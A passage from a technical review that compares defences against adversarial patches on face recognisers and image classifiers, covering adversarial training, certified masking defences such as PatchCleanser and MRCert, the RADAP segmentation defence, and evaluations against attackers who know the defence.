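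In training, the module chooses ten sets of patterns for each photograph and rebuilds the face from each set. A set scores well if it uses few patterns and the rebuilt face is close to the clean original in both embedding and pixels. The module then becomes more likely to choose sets like those that scored above average. A memory of 128 typical attack patterns helps it recognise similar attacks later.

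Ren and colleagues call the training self-supervised because the method generates its own attacks, without labels or ready-made examples. A slowly changing copy of the module cleans a photograph, and a single-step attack alters the photograph so that the cleaned face moves away from the original. The copy changes slowly so that the attacks don't vary too much from one step to the next.

Ren and colleagues trained the module with and without weak single-step attacks, keeping everything else the same, and tested it with ArcFace on LFW against attacks spread over the whole image. Under PGD, a strong many-step attack, adversarial training reduced the equal error rate from 40.6% to 14.2%, compared with 29.8% for PIN. On clean photographs the rate was about 1% with or without adversarial training.

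The method had only a slight advantage against stickers. In the forehead sticker test that Ren and colleagues had used for PIN, 98.4% of faces no longer matched the target, compared with 97.6% for PIN. When an attacker who knew the method designed the changes to survive the rebuilding, the equal error rate under PGD rose from 14.2% to 38.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The method also failed on some faces turned to the side, because the patterns came mostly from frontal photographs, and on a partly covered face, because covering part of a face makes it harder to match even without an attack.

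### Current face models

*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains current face recognisers, though against a digital attack. The attacker uses an image generator to make small changes to a person's age, pose or expression that lower the match with the enrolled photograph, then submits the edited image electronically, so it never passes through a camera. Training uses a three-step attack, which is weaker than the 30-step version used for testing. The model also trains on faint pixel changes added on top of the edits.

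Training helped one recogniser match more genuine LFW pairs under attack. The share it matched rose from 70.8% to 84.3% at a medium attack strength and from 39.5% to 50.7% at the highest. On photographs from VGG-Face, the gain at the highest strength was only 0.7 percentage points, from 34.6% to 35.3%. People also found it hard to tell whether the most heavily edited faces showed the same person, so the highest strength is closer to a stress test than a realistic attack.

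The same experiments compared training with purification. When the attacker ignored the defence, DiffPure did up to six percentage points worse than no defence against the researchers' own attack. It did much better against DiffPrivate, an attack that also leaves faint pixel changes for a purifier to remove. The trained model did better than DiffPure against both attacks. Changes to age or pose leave no foreign pattern for a purifier to remove, so training has an advantage here that it may not have against a patch.

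*PBCAT* (2025) extends adversarial training for object detectors. Earlier training of this kind dealt only with patches, while *PBCAT* is also meant to defend against attacks absent from its training, such as clothing covered in an adversarial texture. Under one such texture attack, it improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences. Finding a person in a scene is a different task from telling two faces apart, so this result supports adversarial training in general more than its use in face recognition.

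### What robust training costs

The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the attack used in training. Training on whole-image changes lowered the ten-person recogniser's clean accuracy from 98.9% to below 70% at worst. In open-set face recognition, Ren and colleagues measured an equal error rate on clean photographs of 2.6% for a recogniser that relied on adversarial training alone, compared with 0.4% for ordinary ArcFace.

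Training on rectangles reduced accuracy on clean images much less. DOA's accuracy on the ten faces stayed between 97.4% and 98.7%, although on the full set of traffic signs the most robust version fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. *StyleAT* matched at least as many clean LFW pairs as the original models did, but at a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in a hundred. A border gate may work at one in a million, where a small loss of detail in the embedding could matter much more.

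Long training time is a second drawback. Using one graphics card and images of just 64 by 64 pixels, Arvinte and colleagues needed 25 hours for DOA and 11 for their own method. They also needed about 14 hours to train the image generator, so their method saves time only when someone reuses the generator. *StyleAT* took four days on eight graphics cards for each recogniser. Preparing the training photographs, which is done only once, took the equivalent of about nine days on a single card. The researchers also had to repeat the training to find good settings.

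Stronger attacks would have taken far more computing time. DiffPrivate takes about 79 seconds per image, so using it on each of *StyleAT*'s 52,269 training pairs in all eight rounds of training would occupy one GPU for about 380 days. In practice, defenders therefore train on weak attacks and hope that the protection extends to strong ones.

It is reasonable to hope that a model trained on some attacks will resist similar ones. DOA also resisted patterns shaped like triangles and hearts, and *StyleAT* improved results against DiffPrivate without training on it. But when Shapira and colleagues retrained DOA for comparison, it sometimes did worse against their edits than a model with no defence.

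Ren and colleagues found that adversarial training failed more clearly on a published set of digital adversarial examples, which were built on one face model to fool others. Three adversarially trained recognisers had equal error rates of 39% to 40% on these images, about the same as ordinary ArcFace at 39.7%. The researchers think that adversarial training concentrates on the latest attacks, so fixing one weakness can create another. With PIN, the equal error rate was 22%.

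## The case for provable guarantees against patches

A defence that withstands every attack its designers try may still fail against one they didn't think of. Local gradients smoothing, which darkens the busiest parts of an image, did well in its designers' tests. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that Chiang and colleagues later showed that neither this method nor digital watermarking was effective against an attacker who knew the defence.

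Testing can't show that a defence resists every patch, because an experiment can try only a few of them. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 256 levels, there are about 10^7,398 different patches for every position in the image. A proof can cover them all, including those an attacker would design with full knowledge of the defence.

### What a certificate promises

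A certificate against patches concerns one image x with a correct label y, and a set of regions that an attacker might alter, such as every 32 by 32 square. It guarantees that

D(x′) = y for every x′ that differs from x only inside one of those regions

where D is the defended classifier. The attacker can choose the region and put any pixel values in it.

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images for which the proof succeeds. If that share is 60%, no patch of the stated size can push accuracy on the test set below 60%. Testers therefore don't need to invent adaptive attacks to measure certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack may be higher than 60%, because the proof can fail for an image even when no such patch would fool the model.

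Measuring certified accuracy requires clean images with known labels. Images from a camera at a gate have no labels and may not be clean, so certified accuracy estimates how well a system would hold up in general and doesn't guarantee a correct result for any particular photograph.

### Limiting what a patch can influence

Chiang and colleagues obtained the first of these certificates with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest values each unit of the network could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where b is an unaltered pixel with value 0.4 and a lies under the patch, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The unit's output then lies between −0.4 and 1.6, and the method uses that range to compute bounds for the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no patch can change the answer.

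The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, because the method assumes every unit can take its worst value at once, even if no single patch could cause that. Training the network to keep them narrow takes so much computation that the method works only for small networks and small images. On CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, it certified 30.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%.

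Other certified defences limit how many units a patch can reach. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard use networks whose units each respond to a small window of the image, called a receptive field. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, in *PatchGuard*, describe their defence as combining small receptive fields with masking. If the windows are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, a 224-pixel image has 26 by 26, or 676, units. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 windows in each direction, so it can corrupt at most 36 units.

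Clipped BagNet also limits how much each unit can contribute. If a unit can give any label between 0 and 1 points, the 36 corrupted units can take at most 36 points from the correct label and add at most 36 to a wrong one, so a patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 72 points. PatchGuard instead masks out the block of units that gives a label the most support, because a patch can affect the prediction only through such a block.

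Derandomised smoothing, by Levine and Feizi, classifies an image by vote. It blanks out everything except a narrow band of the image, classifies what is left, and repeats this for every position of the band. If the band is 19 pixels wide and has 224 positions, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. The patch can therefore move at most 50 votes from the correct label to a rival, so it cannot change the result if the correct label leads by more than 100 votes.

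In all three designs, each unit or vote depends on a small part of the picture, which makes recognition harder even without an attack. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was about 44% to 55%, while ordinary networks reached more than 80%.

### Masking a patch whose position is unknown

PatchCleanser masks parts of an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. If a mask covers the patch, the classifier can use the rest of the image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries a set of masks chosen so that at least one must cover all of it.

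For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up
m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so the first mask just covers it. A patch that starts at pixel 33 extends one pixel past the first mask, but the second mask covers it. Using the same six positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

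Covering the patch isn't enough, because the attacker may control the classifier's answers on the other masked images. The defender could then have one honest answer among 36 without knowing which it is. PatchCleanser finds it in two rounds:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they don't, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority, adds every mask in the set as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all of these answers agree with the first mask's answer, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise it discards that mask and moves on to the next.

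If no mask passes the second round, PatchCleanser returns the majority answer from the first.

In a hypothetical example, a photograph of Ana contains a patch that makes a closed-set recogniser answer "Ben". PatchCleanser applies 36 masks, one at a time. One covers the patch and gives "Ana", two cover part of it and give "Carl", and the other 33 give "Ben". PatchCleanser then tests the "Ana" and "Carl" images by adding a second mask in each position. It rejects "Carl" because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "Ana". The first mask in the "Ana" image already covers the patch, so if the recogniser still recognises Ana with a second mask added, all the answers are "Ana". PatchCleanser then returns "Ana", although 33 of the first answers were "Ben".

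### Why correct answers under every pair of masks are enough

The tester certifies a clean image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks. Pairing a mask with itself is the same as using a single mask, which adds 36 more images, for a total of 666. If the classifier mislabels any of them, the image is not certified.

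If the condition holds, PatchCleanser can't return a wrong label for any patch of the stated size. It has three ways to return a label, and each is safe:

- **All the first-round answers agree.** They can't agree on a wrong label, because one mask removes the patch and its answer is correct.
- **One mask's answer survives the second round.** That answer can't be wrong, because one of the second masks removes the patch. Its answer is correct and would break the agreement.
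- **PatchCleanser falls back on the majority.** If the majority were wrong, the mask that removes the patch would have disagreed with it and gone into the second round. All its answers there would have been correct, so PatchCleanser would already have returned the correct label.

Nobody has to build a patch to carry out this check. The tester needs only the clean image, its label and the masks.

### What the proofs have achieved

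The table shows accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The smoothed vision transformer, from *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), is a later version of derandomised smoothing.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
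| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |

PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was less than one percentage point below the 84.8% of the same classifier without a defence. On an easier set of ten ImageNet classes, it certified 96.4% of images. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certificates to images with several labels, still treated PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with one label.

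Certified accuracy depends heavily on the size, shape and number of patches the attacker can use. It fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and to 20.5% for one of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who could use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, from a compact block to a strip 224 pixels long. Six mask shapes are enough to cover all of these rectangles, but certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker had to use a square of the same area. With two separate 1% squares it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square.

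The proof also relies on the classifier still labelling images correctly when large areas are blanked out. Xiang and colleagues trained theirs with two 128-pixel squares blanked out of each image, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looks for better ways to train for this. PatchCleanser therefore usually needs some retraining to do well, although it doesn't require a particular kind of network.

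PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image on one graphics card. With fewer masks it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3%. The 0.67-second wait would be tolerable at a passport gate but not for a camera checking hundreds of faces a minute.

A system is easier to certify if it may refuse to answer. Minority Reports, an earlier defence, masks the image in much the same way, but when the answers are inconsistent it only raises an alarm. Its certified accuracy reached 74.3%, with some loss of clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can force such a system to abstain every time, which matters less at a locked door than in a driverless car.

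### Newer certificates

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round of masking. They arrange the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, against PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

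However, their theorems are about whether the masks cover the patch, and it isn't clear that the rule for choosing a label is safe. Suppose k is 6 and the six masks that cover the patch give "Ana". If the patch makes one more masked image come out as "Ana" and the rest as "Ben", "Ana" appears seven times and the rule returns "Ben". Such a patch may be hard to make, but a proof has to allow for it. Until one does, the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's figure.

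In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider photographs that may or may not have been attacked already. They prove that earlier masking methods can never certify a photograph on which an attack has already succeeded. These methods issue a certificate only if every masked version gets the same label as the unmasked photograph. After a successful attack, the unmasked photograph gets the wrong label and the version whose mask covers the patch gets the right one, so the labels differ.

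MRCert guarantees a label when it can prove that it would return the same label for every image that differs from the received one only inside a single region. If somebody attacked the photograph, the clean original differs from it only inside the patch, so the original is one of those images and MRCert would have given it the same label.

To get such a proof, MRCert uses up to four masks at a time:

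1. If no pair of masks changes the photograph's label, MRCert returns that label. It adds a certificate if no set of three masks changes the label either.
2. Otherwise it looks for a single mask whose label survives any two further masks, which suggests that the mask has removed the patch. It returns that mask's label, with a certificate if a mask's label survives any three further masks.
3. If there is no such mask, it looks for a pair with the same property, in case the photograph has two patches. It issues no certificate here.

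Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the photographs that fooled the unprotected classifier. *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster defence related to PatchCleanser that can also mask the network's internal features, certified none, as the theory predicts. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert certified 24.8%.

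MRCert's extra masks reduce the number of clean photographs it can certify. It certified 57.8% of them at a patch size of 16 pixels and 39.5% at 32 pixels, compared with 63.5% and 53.4% for PatchCURE. Its guarantee for both a clean photograph and all its attacked versions also fails at fairly small patch sizes. That guarantee requires the same condition as PatchCURE's guarantee against two patches, and PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. Each of those patches covers 4.6% of the image, less than Sharif and colleagues' printed glasses. A certified label can also be wrong, since the classifier may have misclassified the clean photograph too.

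Another approach is to verify a network as it stands, without putting masks in front of it. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) divide the image into small groups of pixels and let the attacker change one group by up to ε. Checking every group separately is slow, so they solve a single larger problem in which the attacker can spread the same total change over several groups:

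(change in group 1) + (change in group 2) + … ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, an attacker could change one group by 0.1, or two groups by 0.06 and 0.04. Only the first is a real attack under the original rules. A proof that covers both therefore covers every real attack, but it may fail because of an attack that nobody could carry out. The method also replaces the network's exact behaviour with a looser description, called a semidefinite relaxation, that a computer can optimise efficiently.

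The method verified 91% of 100 handwritten digits on a small adversarially trained network, while earlier verifiers managed at most 70%. But the network had only two hidden layers of 20 units, each group had four pixels, and the proof covered only one chosen wrong label. On a larger network with ordinary training, two older verifiers reached 84%, compared with 69% for this method. More basically, these figures don't show how the networks would perform against a printed sticker, because the proofs limit how far each group can change and a sticker can replace a pixel completely.

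### Printing, light and the position of the face

A certificate that allows any pixel values inside the region also covers the colour errors introduced by printing, so a certified defence doesn't need to model them. It also covers shadows, creases and camera noise inside the region. The argument still holds when there is noise elsewhere in the photograph, because x is the photograph that the camera would have taken at that moment without the patch.

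Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *CertVLA* about a defence for robots that turn camera images into movements. Their guarantee holds for any content and any physical transformation as long as the altered area fits within the stated size. They tested it on a real robot arm that picked up and placed objects, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded nine times without an attack, four times with a patch in view and six times with the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a certificate covering every decision. The proof still applies in the physical world, but ten trials are too few to show reliably how often the defence would succeed.

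The size condition is easy to break by accident. Lens blur spreads a patch's colours past its edges, and image compression can mix them with neighbouring pixels, so the defender has to allow for a region somewhat larger than the object. If a very bright patch makes the camera reduce its exposure, the whole photograph darkens and the certificate no longer applies.

Light projected onto a face can change nearly all of its pixels, and make-up can cover the eyes, cheeks and mouth together. A defender could in principle allow for a region that large, but a mask big enough to cover it would also hide the features needed to recognise the person.

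A certificate for the recogniser alone doesn't cover attacks on face alignment. Suppose a patch near one eye causes the alignment step to rotate the face by a few degrees. The patch covers a small part of the original photograph, but the rotation changes pixels all over the crop that reaches the recogniser. PatchCleanser's proof applies to any function that turns an image into a label, so an operator could apply it to the whole system by masking the original camera image and running detection, alignment and recognition on every masked copy. The operator would then have to run all three steps 36 times or more, and the face detector would have to work on masked images.

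### Why faces are difficult

There appears to be no published certificate for face verification against patches. The certificates that exist for face recognition mostly concern other kinds of change. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used randomised smoothing to certify recognisers against changes to facial features that preserve the person's identity, and found certified accuracy "remarkably low". *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) examined a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. For 100 pairs of small photographs, it bounded the share of altered versions, such as faces turned to a new angle, that would leave the decision unchanged.

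One reason is that the methods above compare labels. PatchCleanser can check whether a closed-set recogniser gives a photograph the same name under every mask, but an open-set recogniser outputs an embedding, which every mask will change at least slightly. CertVLA faces a similar problem because a robot's movements are also lists of numbers. It measures how much masks normally change the movements on clean runs and accepts differences within a calibrated tolerance. A similar tolerance might work for embeddings, but it would have to be tight enough that two different people's embeddings didn't fall within it.

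Verification has two possible outcomes, match and no match, so in principle the system could use a simpler rule and accept a person only if her photograph matches the enrolled one under every mask. Suppose an impostor's glasses raise her score to 0.8, above a threshold of 0.7. One mask covers the glasses completely, her score under that mask is perhaps 0.2, and the system rejects her whatever the pattern on the frames. The proof needs only one round of masking and holds for any impostor whose bare face stays below the threshold under every mask.

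This rule would also reject some honest users, such as a phone's owner who scores 0.9 normally but 0.6 with a mask over her eyes. Lowering the threshold would let her in, but it would also admit more strangers. The rule gives no protection against dodging, because someone trying to avoid a match only has to score below the threshold under one mask. To guarantee a watch-list match, PatchCleanser would need that person's face to match under every pair of masks, including a pair that hides the eyes and mouth.

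Glasses are also difficult because their frames are long and thin and surround the part of the face that recognisers tend to rely on most. Frames 160 pixels wide and 50 pixels high might cover only 6.5% of a 224-pixel face image, but a rectangular mask has to cover everything between the rims too. With six mask positions in each direction, PatchCleanser's formulas give a mask of 170 by 79 pixels, which hides 27% of the image. Two such masks can hide more than half of it, and the recogniser would have to identify the person correctly from what remains.

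A defender who expected only glasses could use a mask in the shape of the frames, or always blank out the area around the eyes. Blanking out the area gives a perfect guarantee against anything placed there, because the recogniser never receives those pixels. But it also removes the eyes from every honest user's image and doesn't protect against a sticker on the forehead.

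## What happens when the attacker changes the shape or knows the defence

A certificate covers only patches up to a stated size, and the reliability of a defence without one depends on how closely its designers' tests matched real attacks. Most tests so far have assumed that the attacker uses an expected shape and ignores the defence. But an attacker can wear a respirator instead of glasses, or find out which filter protects the recogniser and design a pattern that gets past it.

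In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared five earlier defences with their own on faces, using attacks of several shapes. They then repeated part of the comparison with an attacker who knew the defence.

### Blanking out the patch and training for the gap

RADAP works on the data side by finding a patch and blanking it out, and on the model side by training the recogniser to manage without the missing part of the face. It has four steps:

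1. Train the recogniser on photographs with irregular areas blanked out.
2. Take other photographs and fill irregular areas with adversarial patterns made against that recogniser.
3. Train a U-Net on these photographs to mark each pixel as "patch" or "not patch". Mistakes near the edge of a patch count for more.
4. When the system is in use, tidy up the U-Net's marks with a coarse grid, then blank out the marked area.

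Training of this kind usually blanks out rectangles, but glasses and respirators aren't rectangular. Liu and colleagues get more varied shapes by generating a random, smooth grey image and keeping its brightest pixels. In a 112 by 112 pixel image, the brightest 10% is about 1,254 pixels, which form a few rounded blobs.

RADAP's grid step, called "split and fill", protects against an attacker who knows the U-Net. It divides the image into 64 cells of 14 by 14 pixels. If the U-Net marks more than 14 of the 196 pixels in a cell, RADAP blanks out the whole cell. Otherwise it leaves the cell alone. If an attacker designs a pattern that hides nine-tenths of the patch from the U-Net, the U-Net still marks about 20 pixels in a cell that lies entirely under the patch, so RADAP blanks out the whole cell. But blanking out cells at the edge of a patch also removes uncovered skin that the recogniser could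 have used.

### Six defences and five shapes

Liu and colleagues used photographs of 100 people and MobileFaceNet, a small recognition network designed for phones. They simulated dodging attacks by altering pixels inside each shape. No pixel could change by more than 30% of the brightness range, so the attack was weaker than a real patch in that respect. The table gives the percentage of photographs identified correctly when the attacker ignored the defence.

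| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Random rectangles | Irregular shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.43 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 14.12 | 5.51 |
| DOA | 80.07 | 3.15 | 24.58 | 1.20 | 30.77 | 12.47 |
| JPEG compression | 88.57 | 29.96 | 32.44 | 0.02 | 39.90 | 14.19 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 87.59 | 47.26 | 60.75 | 13.35 | 54.90 | 22.40 |
| PatchCleanser | 92.70 | 5.18 | 63.21 | 0.44 | 49.30 | 12.10 |
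| Segment and Complete | 92.97 | 30.76 | 90.66 | 79.24 | 88.98 | 21.83 |
| RADAP without fill-in | 94.00 | 91.39 | 92.55 | 87.46 | 92.11 | 78.86 |
| RADAP with fill-in | 94.01 | 84.72 | 91.28 | 83.55 | 89.97 | 69.79 |

The older defences' performance varied greatly with the shape of the attack. Segment and Complete worked well against stickers and rectangles but failed on about seven in ten photographs with glasses. PatchCleanser did reasonably well on stickers but almost never succeeded on glasses or respirators, which is unsurprising because it relies on masks large enough to cover the whole attack.

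The older defences also did better against impersonation than dodging. With glasses, DOA identified 29.21% of photographs correctly, PatchCleanser 30.69% and Segment and Complete 61.99%. RADAP's results hardly changed.

RADAP kept its lead when Liu and colleagues tested it with three other recognition networks, and when they used three stronger attack methods. The test favoured it somewhat, because the same generator produced both the irregular shapes and RADAP's training examples. RADAP was not trained on glasses, stickers or respirators, so its results on those are better evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar shape.

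Liu and colleagues then applied the U-Net, without retraining it, to open-set recognisers. The table gives the TAR on LFW at a FAR of 0.1% under the glasses attack. ArcFace, MagFace and MV-Softmax are ways of training a recogniser, and the other names in the table are networks.

| Recogniser | JPEG compression | Local gradients smoothing | Segment and Complete | RADAP without fill-in | RADAP with fill-in |
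|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, MobileFaceNet | 8.36 | 32.83 | 0.00 | 83.93 | 73.10 |
| MagFace, MobileFaceNet | 8.70 | 29.43 | 0.66 | 79.63 | 76.03 |
| MV-Softmax, MobileFaceNet | 6.56 | 42.16 | 0.33 | 85.13 | 84.13 |
| MV-Softmax, IResNet50 | 49.06 | 73.66 | 6.46 | 97.93 | 96.46 |
| MV-Softmax, Swin-T | 91.00 | 97.10 | 2.23 | 98.83 | 97.73 |

Segment and Complete did worse here than JPEG compression on every recogniser. On Swin-T, JPEG compression kept the TAR at 91%, so Segment and Complete itself probably caused much of the drop in TAR seen with it. Its completion step may have covered the eyes as well as the frames.

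The choice of recogniser mattered too. The local gradients smoothing filter had a TAR of 29.43% with one recogniser and 97.10% with another. The comparison leaves out DOA and PatchCleanser.

### How much each half contributes

Liu and colleagues also tested the two halves of RADAP separately. They trained the recogniser in three ways and combined each version with different methods of locating the glasses, including one given their exact position. The figures are again percentages of photographs identified correctly under the glasses attack.

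| Recogniser trained on | No filter | Exact position known | Segment and Complete | RADAP's U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.00 | 64.23 | 3.69 | 63.81 |
| Photographs with rectangles blanked out | 0.00 | 88.70 | 30.76 | 88.62 |
| Photographs with irregular areas blanked out | 0.00 | 91.42 | 29.50 | 91.39 |

Training on blanked-out faces did nothing by itself. It teaches a model to cope with missing information, but adversarial glasses add misleading information, which the model still used. Blanking out exactly the right pixels restored an ordinary recogniser's accuracy to only 64.23%, because the recogniser had never learned to identify people with that part of the face missing. Doing both raised accuracy to 91.42%, and the U-Net came within 0.03 points of that.

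DIFFender repaints the eyes, but blanking them out worked well here without inventing any facial detail, at least for recognising 100 known people. Training on blanked-out faces also raised accuracy on unattacked photographs from 89.43% to 94.09%, whereas adversarial training often lowers it.

The table also shows that a purifier's published accuracy depends partly on the recogniser behind it, which makes purifiers harder to compare. Segment and Complete scored 30.76% in the main comparison with a recogniser trained on images with rectangles blanked out, but only 3.69% with an ordinary recogniser.

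### Why DOA has two such different results

DOA did well against simulated glasses in tests by Wu and colleagues, who designed it. Xie and colleagues put its accuracy in those tests at about 85%, but in Liu and colleagues' test it was 3.15%. Both experiments tested a defence called DOA but differed in almost every other way.

| | Wu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People to tell apart | 10 | 100 |
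| Image size | 224 by 224 | 112 by 112 |
| Network | VGG-Face, with new final layers | MobileFaceNet |
| Glasses attack | Up to 300 steps, any pixel value | 100 steps, limited change per pixel |
| DOA's accuracy without an attack | 97.4% to 98.7% | 80.07% |
| Who ran DOA | Its designers | Designers of a competing defence |

Attack strength is unlikely to explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues used fewer steps and allowed smaller changes. The number of people probably matters more, because an attacker trying to dodge a ten-person recogniser has nine wrong names to aim for, while one facing a 100-person recogniser has 99. Wu and colleagues' recogniser also had an advantage because they took their ten people from the VGG-Face dataset, so the layers they reused had probably learned from photographs of the same people.

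DOA's training also seems to have gone badly in the second setting. It lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs by more than nine points, and accuracy against random rectangles, which DOA trains on, was only 30.77%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy had stayed above 96% with square patches covering 15% of the image. MobileFaceNet may be too small to learn both tasks, DOA may have needed settings that its designers would have found, or Liu and colleagues' rectangles may have covered more of the face. Neither paper changed one factor at a time, so their results can't separate these explanations.

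Neither number is a general measure of DOA's robustness. The high one shows that training on rectangles can work when the recognition problem is easy, but the low one shows that this success doesn't automatically carry over to a harder problem. RADAP's 91.39% calls for similar caution, because it also comes from a test that its designers ran with settings they chose.

A comparison by people who didn't design any of the defences is better evidence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 patch defences on systems that detect people, using the same attacks for all of them. Across 11 detectors, the average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding people without raising false alarms, was 30.74 without a defence, 56.23 with DIFFender, 60.88 with Segment and Complete and 71.58 with local gradients smoothing. Kang and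 colleagues, who designed DIFFender, had found the opposite order on faces. The tasks are different, so neither ranking refutes the other, but neither is a good guide to how the defences would rank on another task.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the defence that locates patches most accurately does not necessarily protect the detector best. NAPGuard was the best at outlining patches, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at outlining them. Liu and colleagues' results with a known glasses position suggest the same.

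### Attackers who know the filter

Attackers rely on calculating how a small change to each pixel affects the model's answer, and many filters contain a step that breaks this calculation. If a filter blanks out every pixel with a suspicion score above 0.5, raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 has no effect on the output. The calculation returns zero, so the attack stalls and the defence looks robust even if a successful pattern exists.

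Testers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They keep the real filter when they compute the model's output, but replace it with a smooth approximation when they work out which way to change the pixels. For a filter that leaves most of the image alone, the simplest approximation is to assume that it does nothing.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested local gradients smoothing and digital watermarking on ImageNet photographs. Using the same classifiers as the defences' designers, they first reproduced the good results against an ordinary attack. They then repeated the attack, this time accounting for the filter.

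| Defence | Patch width | Accuracy when attacker ignores the defence | Accuracy when attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

This was not a strong attack, because the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image. Naseer and colleagues had claimed that smoothing would withstand BPDA, but Chiang and colleagues did not need BPDA to attack it, because the smoothing step lets through enough information for an ordinary gradient calculation to work.

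Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on faces, with dodging attacks on the closed-set recogniser. The table gives percentages identified correctly.

| Defence | Glasses, defence ignored | Glasses, defence known | Respirator, defence ignored | Respirator, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 29.96 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 47.26 | 18.09 | 13.35 | 0.00 |
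| Segment and Complete | 30.76 | 14.42 | 79.24 | 69.83 |
| RADAP without fill-in | 91.39 | 16.45 | 87.46 | 4.61 |
| RADAP with fill-in | 84.72 | 82.85 | 83.55 | 81.81 |
| DOA | 3.15 | 3.15 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| PatchCleanser | 5.18 | 5.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

RADAP's U-Net is a neural network, so an adversarial pattern can fool it, just as one can fool the recogniser. Without the fill-in step, accuracy under the glasses attack fell from 91.39% to 16.45% when the attacker knew the defence. The fill-in step lowers accuracy by about seven points against an attacker who ignores the defence and raises it by 66 points against one who knows it. Leaving it out would make sense only if the operator expected very few informed attackers.

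DOA's figures did not fall, which fits the argument that a robust model has no separate filter for an attacker to study, but they were already very low. PatchCleanser's figures are also identical in both tests. Liu and colleagues reason that PatchCleanser has no step that hides information from the attacker, but an attack aimed at its masked copies of the image might still have lowered its figures.

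RADAP's 82.85% probably overstates its worst-case performance. One sign is that Segment and Complete did better on irregular shapes when the attacker knew about the defence, rising from 21.83% to 26.29%. An informed attacker can always use the old attack, so the informed attack in this test was not the strongest one available. Liu and colleagues replaced the U-Net's yes-or-no decision with a smooth one, but they don't describe an attack aimed at the fill-in rule. They also tested only one closed-set recogniser in this way, and they acknowledge that a neural network in the filter makes a proof difficult.

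### How much the attacker has to know

Learning what kind of defence a system uses is much easier than getting its exact weights. Xie and colleagues tested their detectors of adversarial hats and glasses separately against attackers with each kind of knowledge. The attacker designed each pattern to fool both ArcFace and a detector. When she knew only the method, she designed the pattern against her own detector and then used it on a different one. The table gives the share of attacks that the detectors missed.

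| Detector | Method known: hats | Method known: glasses | Weights known: hats | Weights known: glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 8.65% to 46.58% | 3.30% to 18.54% | 100% | 99.14% |
| Nine equal blocks | 0% | 0% to 0.10% | 95.25% | 68.63% |
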